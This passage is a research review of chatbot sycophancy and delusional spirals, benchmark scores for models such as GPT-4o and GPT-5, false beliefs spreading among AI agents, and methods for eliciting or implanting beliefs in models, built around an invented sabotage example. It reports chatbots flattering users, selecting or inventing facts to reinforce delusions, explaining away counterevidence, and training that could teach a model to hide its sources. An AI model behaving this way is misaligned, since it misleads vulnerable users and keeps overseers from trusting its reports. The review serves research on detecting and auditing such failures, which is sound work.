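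1. The user states an opinion. The more confident she is in an answer, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent it.
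4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The user starts with 50% confidence in the falsehood, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. The chatbot is sycophantic in a proportion π of the rounds and impartial in the rest. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the falsehood. Each reported fact multiplies or divides her odds by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more facts for the falsehood than for the truth.

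Users almost never reached that point with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that was always sycophantic, because the conversation amplified whichever opinion they happened to voice early on. Even a π of 0.1 raised the rate significantly. Chatbots that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything helps, but the chatbot can still choose which of the two true facts to report. If the user voices the falsehood, the chance that at least one fact supports it is

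1 − (3/5)² = 0.64

An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. If the user voices the truth, the sycophantic chatbot reports a fact that supports the falsehood only when both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. With a π of 1, the average reply makes the user more confident in the falsehood once she is more than about 71% confident in it. If the conversation had no time limit, about 15% of users would at some point reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with about 0.8% with an impartial chatbot. Every statement the user heard would be true, and her only mistake would be to treat selected facts as a random sample. Costello and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-4o strengthened people's conspiracy beliefs with mostly accurate claims, suggest that selecting facts can also mislead real people.

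Warning users is another partial remedy. When the simulated user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated π during the conversation, far fewer conversations ended in a spiral. But the rate was still above the impartial baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher values it fell, because constant agreement is easy to notice. For these informed users, a chatbot limited to true facts was more dangerous than one that made facts up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, also continued to spiral after he began to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

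The simulations show that sycophancy alone can in principle cause a spiral, but not how much of a real spiral it explains. The simulated user has no other source of information, whereas the company's directors can read the backup logs. The simulated chatbot also chooses each reply regardless of its earlier ones, so the model leaves out the pathway that had the largest average influence in the real logs.

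### Scores for real chatbots

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested two chatbots in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user open to conspiracies, mania or pseudoscience. Half the conversations took place in the public ChatGPT interface, and half went through the API, the connection that software developers use. Two research assistants marked each harmful or helpful behaviour in a reply and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The scores are the average total of these ratings per turn.

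| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o but still scored higher for sycophancy than for pushing back. GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the chat interface, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the chat interface. API audits may therefore not accurately reflect how the product people use behaves.

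Results for GPT-5 through the API also differed between August and October 2025. In an earlier benchmark's August results, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about tenfold. When Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests in October, the balance had reversed. Their sample was small, with 14 conversations per condition, and the two assistants' ratings of individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. But the large differences held whichever grader the researchers used.

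*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models by replaying parts of real logs. It uses 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown a harmful behaviour. At each user message, the model under test writes a reply, and another model scores it. The test then discards that reply and continues with the original chatbot's reply.

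| Model | Replies endorsing a delusion | Replies dismissing counterevidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 6.9% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 22.4% |

Each column comes from stretches of conversation chosen for that behaviour, so the rates would be lower in ordinary conversations. This selection also explains much of the gap between the original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, and GPT-4o in the replay. The second column uses the same unreliable code as the catalogue. Still, the differences in the first column are large, and newer models weren't consistently better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, compared with 47.7% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

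Short tests can miss failures that become more common as a conversation gets longer. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before messages in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Another 100 messages of history raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for how often it had already behaved that way. *SPINE* (2026), which tested whether seven models would keep to a correct position for up to 25 turns against a mistaken user, also found that failures kept accumulating after the fifth turn. Some models gave in even though their visible reasoning still contained the right answer.

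The replay discards every new reply, so it shows whether a model will continue another chatbot's delusion, but not whether the model would have started one or recovered from its own mistake.

### A graph over five turns

All these studies label messages, but a label can't show whether a delusional message adds a new culprit or repeats an old claim. An auditor could see the difference by redrawing an actant-relationship graph after every turn. The auditor could then track the number of new actants, the domains joined, the objections that the system turned into support, and the share of edges that trace back to the system's words.

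In an invented example, a director discusses the outages with the AI system over five turns, each a message and a reply. The director first mentions that the backup job copies the database, and the system cites company records showing that the cloud region runs the job. Next the director mentions that Reyes has quarrelled with Cole, and the system answers that Reyes sabotaged the backup job. When the director mentions Northgate's product launch, the system adds that Northgate paid Reyes.

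In the fourth turn, the director objects that Cole vouches for Reyes, and the system answers that Cole is covering for Reyes. In the fifth, the director objects that the server log shows no tampering with the backup job, and the system answers that Reyes altered the log.

| Turn | New actants | Domains joined so far | Objections turned into support so far | Edges that rest only on the system's words |
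|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | none raised | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | none raised | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | none raised | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 10 |

After the fifth turn, the graph is connected, but deleting the four edges in the last column splits it into three pieces. The auditor has to record where each edge first appeared, not who stated it last. For example, the director might later ask what Cole gained from Northgate's payment to Reyes. The director's message would then mention the payment, but its only source would still be the system's third reply.

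The first three measures would also rise in a sound investigation of a real plot, such as Watergate. The last measure is more useful because a system that was reading new records could cite them as sources for its edges, and someone could check those records.

Narrative graph analysis would barely detect some real spirals. A belief that the chatbot is sentient and loves the user needs only two actants, and a false mathematical discovery can stay entirely within mathematics. Counting absorbed objections would also be difficult, because raters agreed poorly about dismissed counterevidence.

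None of these chatbot studies drew such graphs, and there seems to be no published test of the four measures on chat logs. A fair test would need to include ordinary long conversations and investigations of real wrongdoing as well as spirals. It would also need to check whether the graphs predict anything that simple message labels don't.

### False beliefs among AI agents

AI agents that talk to one another come closer to the folklorists' picture of many tellers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built groups of such agents in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. Each agent reads its neighbours' messages, searches a shared simulated web and keeps a private memory. Some agents, called fabricators, have instructions to promote a false claim. The others, called honest agents, decide each round whether to accept the claim. If they do, they write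 a supporting web article, which other agents can then find and treat as evidence.

The researchers tested ten models with 540 invented claims, ranging from highly plausible to impossible. In the worst case, 96.0% of honest agents accepted the claims. When the fabricators stopped posting, acceptance barely fell, because their articles and the agents' memories remained. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general warnings. At best, the interventions reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%.

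Feedback may not be essential here, though the pattern looks like a self-reinforcing rumour. Yu and colleagues note that acceptance stayed high even when honest agents never published anything, so the fabricators' own messages and articles were apparently enough. Each claim is also only that one thing belongs to a category, which is a single edge on a graph. The experiment shows that false claims can spread and persist among agents, but not that agents build them into a plot.

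*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to piecing together an account. Five agents each see part of a story in which people move an object, and they have to work out where it ended up. The researchers ran 120 stories with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. When all five agents were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.50% of runs. When one agent who had seen the final move lied about it, this fell to 14.17%. About half of the failures ended in agreement on the false location, and the rest in no consensus. Part of the fall may come from losing an honest witness, since the liar was one of the agents who knew the answer.

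The false testimony kept spreading through honest agents after the liar had left. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence, just as copied testimony is. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) makes the same point. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes remedies that include tracking where each claim came from.

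Yan and colleagues tracked this by tracing statements back to the original testimony and counting the steps in between, which is close to the last measure in the five-turn example. They had written the stories, so they knew which testimony was false. An auditor of ordinary conversations would not have that knowledge.

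## Reading a model's own beliefs as a graph

A graph of a report or a conversation records what an AI system wrote, which may differ from what the system represents as true. If the system represents Reyes's sabotage as a fact, correcting the report might not stop it from acting on that belief elsewhere, for example by denying Reyes access to the database. An auditor would then want a graph of the system's own beliefs.

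There is no general test of what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting statements a model believes to be false, notes that researchers have mostly relied on common sense or on what the model says in related contexts. Related answers are fairly informative for capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities these models stated outright were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief.

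Asking a capable model is therefore a reasonable way to start. But each of these cases had only one yes-or-no unknown, while the outage report has twelve relationships. A number that predicts a model's answers also might not match anything in the model's internal activity.

### Growing a graph by asking questions

The largest graphs of this kind come from a project called GPTKB. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes its method:

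1. Researchers choose a starting entity. For the first version, they chose the American engineer Vannevar Bush.
2. They ask the model for what it knows about that entity, as triples.
3. The model sorts the objects of those triples into named entities, such as people and films, and plain values, such as dates.
4. Each new entity becomes the subject of the next question, and the process repeats.

The first run used GPT-4o-mini and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours for $3,500. The prompt, printed in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.

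Models don't always follow that instruction. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano et al., 2025) examined a later version with 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. It found that only 16% of marriages and 23% of sibling relationships were recorded in both directions. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the right name 9 times, returned nothing 13 times and made up an answer 78 times. Whether an edge appears can therefore depend on which person the researchers ask about, and asking more questions can add false edges.

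In the same audit, a language model with web search results judged 75% of sampled triples true. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the newest version, which has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. People judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples true. The difference matters for stories because they depend on chains of relationships. If errors are independent, a chain of three links is entirely true with probability 0.84 at the higher rate and 0.42 at the lower one.

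Some of the improvement comes from making clear what each triple is about. GPTKB 2.0 gives every entity a description, which distinguishes Munich the city from *Munich* the film. An automatic judge rated 92.8% of triples true with these descriptions and only 80% without them.

A graph has distinct nodes, but language models have no built-in representation of entities, according to *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026). The software that builds the graph has to decide which phrases refer to the same thing, as it does when it extracts a graph from a text, so even a careful graph of a model's statements partly reflects the software's decisions. About 9% of GPTKB 2.0's merges of differently named entities are wrong.

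GPTKB's graph is connected by construction, because every entity enters it through a chain of questions that leads back to the starting entity. An auditor therefore can't treat its connectedness as a sign that the model has joined separate domains into a story. Ghosh and colleagues also found that only 22.6% of paths that went from an English entity to a non-English one ever returned to English, which suggests that some of the graph's communities reflect language rather than domain.

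These graphs also describe general knowledge from training, which doesn't include Reyes or the backup job. To learn what a model believes about the outages, an auditor would have to include the company's records in the prompt when asking the questions. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which builds such graphs from any model on any topic, might make a smaller, more focused graph easier to produce.

### Removing contradictions

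In *BeliefBank* (2021), Kassner and colleagues use a different kind of belief graph, in which the nodes are whole statements and the edges are logical constraints. Each belief is a sentence labeled true or false, with a strength between 0 and 1. Each constraint links two beliefs, for example by requiring that any poodle is also a dog, and carries a penalty for violations. Consistency is 1 − τ, where τ is the share of applicable constraints that the model's beliefs violate.

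A program can then look for the way to remove the contradictions that adds the smallest total penalty. Suppose a model believes with strength 0.9 that the email signals sabotage, and with strength 0.6 that it is about a rented flat. A constraint forbids holding both beliefs. Keeping both would add a penalty of 1, rejecting the sabotage belief would add 0.9, and rejecting the flat belief would add 0.6, so the program rejects the flat belief. The remaining beliefs are consistent, but the program has rejected the only true one.

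*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) presents REFLEX, a system that builds a graph of a model's beliefs from the statements and rules relevant to a question. REFLEX changes some beliefs to make the set more consistent, then deletes any rule that conflicts with the new set, so part of the consistency comes from discarding inferences the model had accepted.

Kassner and colleagues found that BeliefBank made a model's answers more consistent and more accurate, while REFLEX made answers more consistent without making them less accurate. One likely reason is that BeliefBank's constraints came from outside the model, whereas REFLEX uses rules that the model itself believes. Outside constraints can add true information that the model had not applied.

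*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) proposes something similar for graphs in which language models rate how well claims fit together. It would fix conclusively established facts as true in the graph. This is sensible because people can assess coherence without looking at the world, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* points out. In the outage example, an auditor could confirm that Reyes was moving house that Friday and fix that statement as true. But someone has to choose which facts to fix, and the Post Office would probably have chosen Horizon's figures.

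### Implanting a false story

An auditor who draws out a model's beliefs usually doesn't know which of them are false. Researchers can avoid this problem by implanting a false belief themselves, and this makes implanted beliefs the best test bed available. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared ways of doing so with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The method that worked best, synthetic document finetuning, has three steps:

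1. The researchers describe a world in which the claim is true, over several paragraphs, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model writes many kinds of documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.
3. The researchers train the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

For example, one claim was that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether its answers fitted the false temperature. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They used probes to compare the model's internal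 activity for implanted claims with its activity for true statements.

Models given a persuasive false claim in the prompt passed the generality tests but often abandoned the claim under pressure. Models whose internal components were edited directly did poorly on all three kinds of test. Models trained on synthetic documents usually passed all three. In debates, these models often tried to convince their opponent, citing details from the invented world.

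The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its internal activity for such claims also differed from its activity for genuine knowledge. The outage plot is closer to the plausible claims, because engineers do sometimes sabotage systems. If the analogy holds, neither arguing with the system nor probing its internals would reliably expose a plot like this once the system had learned it thoroughly.

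These experiments would suit a test of narrative graphs unusually well because the description of the invented world is a complete false story. Researchers could list its actants and relationships in advance, then check how many appear in a graph of the model's answers.

### False claims in the prompt

Training on synthetic documents must be repeated for each new claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about up to 10,000 false claims, with the relevant claim placed before each document, and then tested the models on claims they had never seen. On simple questions, the share of responses that treated the new claim as true without citing the prompt rose from 9% for the original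 model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

In one of their transcripts, a model receives a prompt containing the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. The user objects that Apple's history page lists the founding as Cupertino, 1976. The model attributes the confusion to a "well-documented branding strategy" from 2006, which it has made up. One false edge has led the model to add another that explains away the contrary evidence, as in a self-insulating account. This one example doesn't show how often this happens.

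Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the models internally represented the claims as false. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards, and counted words such as "wrong" among the top ten. At the end of a false claim, the original model averaged 0.53 such words and the trained model 0.01, the same as for true claims.

This may be because the model has learned not to flag anything in that part of the prompt, rather than because it believes the claims. When the researchers put other false statements in an ordinary prompt, the trained models still showed some signs of doubt, which almost vanished when the same statements were in the marked part. The internal signal also had a correlation of only 0.03 with how firmly the model held each claim. The model stood by false claims after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations,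 and a further stage of training, which rewarded it for never mentioning the prompt, raised that figure to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that such training could teach a model to hide its source without changing what it believes.

They also report that models act on false facts more when the facts are in a narrative style. If so, a story like the outage plot might influence a system more than a bare accusation would. But they mention this in one sentence about the study's limitations, without figures. The figures they do give, for news articles and policy documents, suggest the opposite. Before the extra training stage, the share of responses that followed a claim without citing the prompt fell from 77% for single sentences to about 40% for documents. Both findings could be right, since a model can act on a claim and still cite the prompt. Even so, there is little evidence that stories persuade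 models better than plain statements.

Implanting beliefs has side effects that a test of narrative graphs would need to control for. When the researchers asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real, the original model gave an average probability of 0.008, while models trained on synthetic documents about a single false claim gave 0.343. A detector that works on such models might be detecting this general credulity rather than the implanted story.

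### Role-play and truth probes

A model can also state falsehoods because it is playing a part. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and tested claims that people believed at the time, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They used truth probes trained on a model's internal activity for 800 true and 800 false statements. On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

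Prompting the model to play a character changed its output but had little effect on the probe's readings. The researchers also trained models in three ways, with different results. The figures below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in truth-probe score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
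| Character training, based on a written description of the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Its row uses different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, character training made models defend their claims at least as often as emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe score less than half as much. An auditor who looked only at behaviour might conclude that both had changed the model equally deeply.

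It is also uncertain what a truth probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. One of their results fits that worry, because the outdated claims seem to have scored about 0.38 even before the model was trained on in-character answers. They scored 0.43 afterward, only 0.05 higher. People wrote about the aether as fact for decades, so a probe that partly tracked familiar wording would rate claims about it above ordinary falsehoods.

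Models may not represent falsehood as a single internal property. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, a truth probe separates impossible statements from true ones but doesn't properly separate them from ordinary falsehoods. A different direction in the model's activity picks out impossible statements almost perfectly. These results cover only 15 topics. They might help explain why absurd implanted beliefs are easier to detect than plausible ones, but that is a guess.

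### Beliefs under pressure

A graph of a model's beliefs would be more useful if the important ones stayed the same across conversations. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, define a core belief partly by how much else depends on it, which is close to the idea behind the removal test. They chose five well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, and pressed 16 models to give them up. In some prompts, they appealed to friendship and trust. In others, they persuaded the model to admit that its knowledge was only a statistical pattern, then argued that it couldn't be sure of anything.

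Every model accepted a false claim at some point. Eight models from October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, while some of their successors, tested in February 2026, took much longer. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it explained horizons, ships, and day and night in ways that fit that claim. In graph terms, the false claim gained several supporting edges within one reply.

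But the test was easy to fail. Each model had five conversations of 20 turns about each fact, and one lapse in those 100 replies counted as failure. A model with an independent 2% chance of lapsing in each reply would fail 87% of the time. Suspending judgement also counted as a lapse. Sokol and colleagues chose facts that seem central to people, without measuring how much depends on them inside the models, and they had no human comparison group. Their results are still a good reason to draw out a model's belief graph in several different conversations and see which edges recur, but they don't show that models lack core beliefs.

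### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

Several methods try to find what a model represents as true without using any human labels, by looking for a consistent set of answers. The oldest of the well-known ones is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements. If the probe gives a statement the probability p and its denial the probability q, the training tries to minimise

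(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the probe gives one of the statements a probability of 0. For "the email signals sabotage" and its denial, the score is perfect either with p = 1 and q = 0 or with p = 0 and q = 1. The formula doesn't determine which answer is true, so researchers usually settle this afterwards by checking which direction gives better results on labelled examples.

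Adding statements doesn't necessarily help. For example, the only rules might be that a statement and its denial have opposite labels, and that the email can't both signal sabotage and be about a flat.

| Statement | What is true | What the directors believe |
|---|---|---|
| The email signals sabotage | False | True |
| The email does not signal sabotage | True | False |
| The email is about a rented flat | True | False |
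| The email is not about a rented flat | False | True |

Both columns satisfy every rule, so two incompatible sets of labels are equally consistent. This problem is simpler than the one in the impossibility results on coherence, which concern how probable a set of claims is.

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) adds a second criterion. It searches for labels that contradict one another as little as possible and that the model can predict from each other. The score for a set of labels is

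score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

α sets the balance between the two parts. Mutual predictability is high when the model assigns a high probability to each label, given all the other statements and their labels. This term excludes many arbitrary sets of labels that happen to be consistent.

ICM works well on some tasks. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for small training sets, models trained on ICM's labels have matched models trained on correct ones. But ICM fails on a task in the paper that introduced it, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the model's idea of a good poem suggested that rule, and ICM did no better than guessing.

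Canavan and colleagues tested a more worrying case, in which the model represents something else more prominently than truth. One of their datasets contains political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. On maths problems, performance also dropped when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. The researchers didn't run ICM itself but a procedure that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work, so the results are only indirect evidence against ICM. They also used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old. But none of the methods they tried was reliable, and combining them helped only partly.

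In the outage example, the competing feature could be what the directors believe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this general problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and knows whether a thief has taken it, while people see only the camera footage. The designers train a "reporter" to answer questions using the system's internal activity. The reporter could learn to translate what the system knows, or it could learn to say what a person watching the footage would believe. If the thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the first reporter says the diamond is gone and the second says it is safe.

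The two reporters agree wherever people can check the answer, so training on those cases can't separate them. Consistency checks can't either, as long as the imagined person's beliefs are consistent. A reporter that imitates people might be detectable because it repeats their contradictions. But a coherent false plot has few contradictions to repeat, so the second column of the table would pass. A belief graph built from that reporter's answers would show the directors' theory, even though the system itself had information about the flat.

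Researchers can add outside information by training a probe on easy questions with known answers and hoping it carries over to harder ones. Canavan and colleagues tried this with number comparisons, and it wasn't reliable either.

### Graphs of attention

Some hallucination detectors also analyse graphs taken from inside a model, but these graphs represent its computation. The nodes are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The edges are attention weights, which control how much information the model takes from each earlier token when it processes a later one.

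| | Actant-relationship graph | Attention graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | People, documents, systems and other actants | Tokens in the prompt and the answer |
| Edges | What one actant does to, or is to, another | How much one token draws on another |
| A bottleneck | Part of the story depends on one actant | Information from many tokens passes through one |

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) looks for bottlenecks using a measure called Forman–Ricci curvature, which is low when information between two tokens depends heavily on a single edge. In all four models tested, the last layer showed more obstructed flow when the answer was a hallucination. Other signs differed between models. During hallucinated answers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B spread attention more thinly over earlier tokens, while in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B tokens attended more to themselves.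 A detector would therefore need adjusting for each model.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) describes CHARM, a neural network trained on the attention graph together with the model's other internal activity. CHARM can score a whole answer or each token in it, and it outperformed other leading detectors on several benchmarks. It can also reproduce simpler rules, such as one that compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. If a token gives an average weight of 0.02 to tokens in the prompt and 0.06 to earlier tokens in the answer, the ratio is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.06), or 0.25. A low ratio suggests that the model is drawing more on its own words than on the records it received.

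The same mathematics can find bottlenecks in both kinds of graph, but an attention bottleneck isn't a linking source. The outage report might mention the email in six sentences, across dozens of tokens, without any of those tokens being a bottleneck, while a comma in a true sentence could be one. The same distinction applies to graphs whose nodes are neurons. Detectors that use these graphs could still help an auditor by showing that the words "signals sabotage" are probably unsupported, but they can't show how much of the story depends on those words.

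### A removal test on beliefs

None of these studies ran a removal test on beliefs extracted from a model. Running one on all of GPTKB 2.0 would probably reveal little. The graph has about ten links to other entities per entity, so deleting one entity would rarely detach more than a few others.

A test on a single story would be more informative, but deleting a node from the auditor's graph doesn't change the model. For each fact, GPTKB 2.0 records which earlier answers led to the question, but not why the model answered as it did. If a model stated that Reyes had a deal with the recruiter, the graph wouldn't show whether that belief depended on the email.

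To find out, researchers would have to change the belief and ask again. They could use synthetic documents to implant the whole outage plot in a model, draw out its beliefs as a graph, and then train it on more documents establishing that the email was about a flat. If the model also stopped believing in the deal with the recruiter, that belief probably depended on the email. If it still believed in the deal, that belief had become independent of the email, and deleting the email from the auditor's graph would have given the wrong answer.

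The experiment would need two controls. Asking the same questions twice without new training would show how much the graph varies by chance. Researchers would also need to implant a true story with the same structure, in which one genuine document connects several domains, because its graph might split into disconnected parts in the same way.
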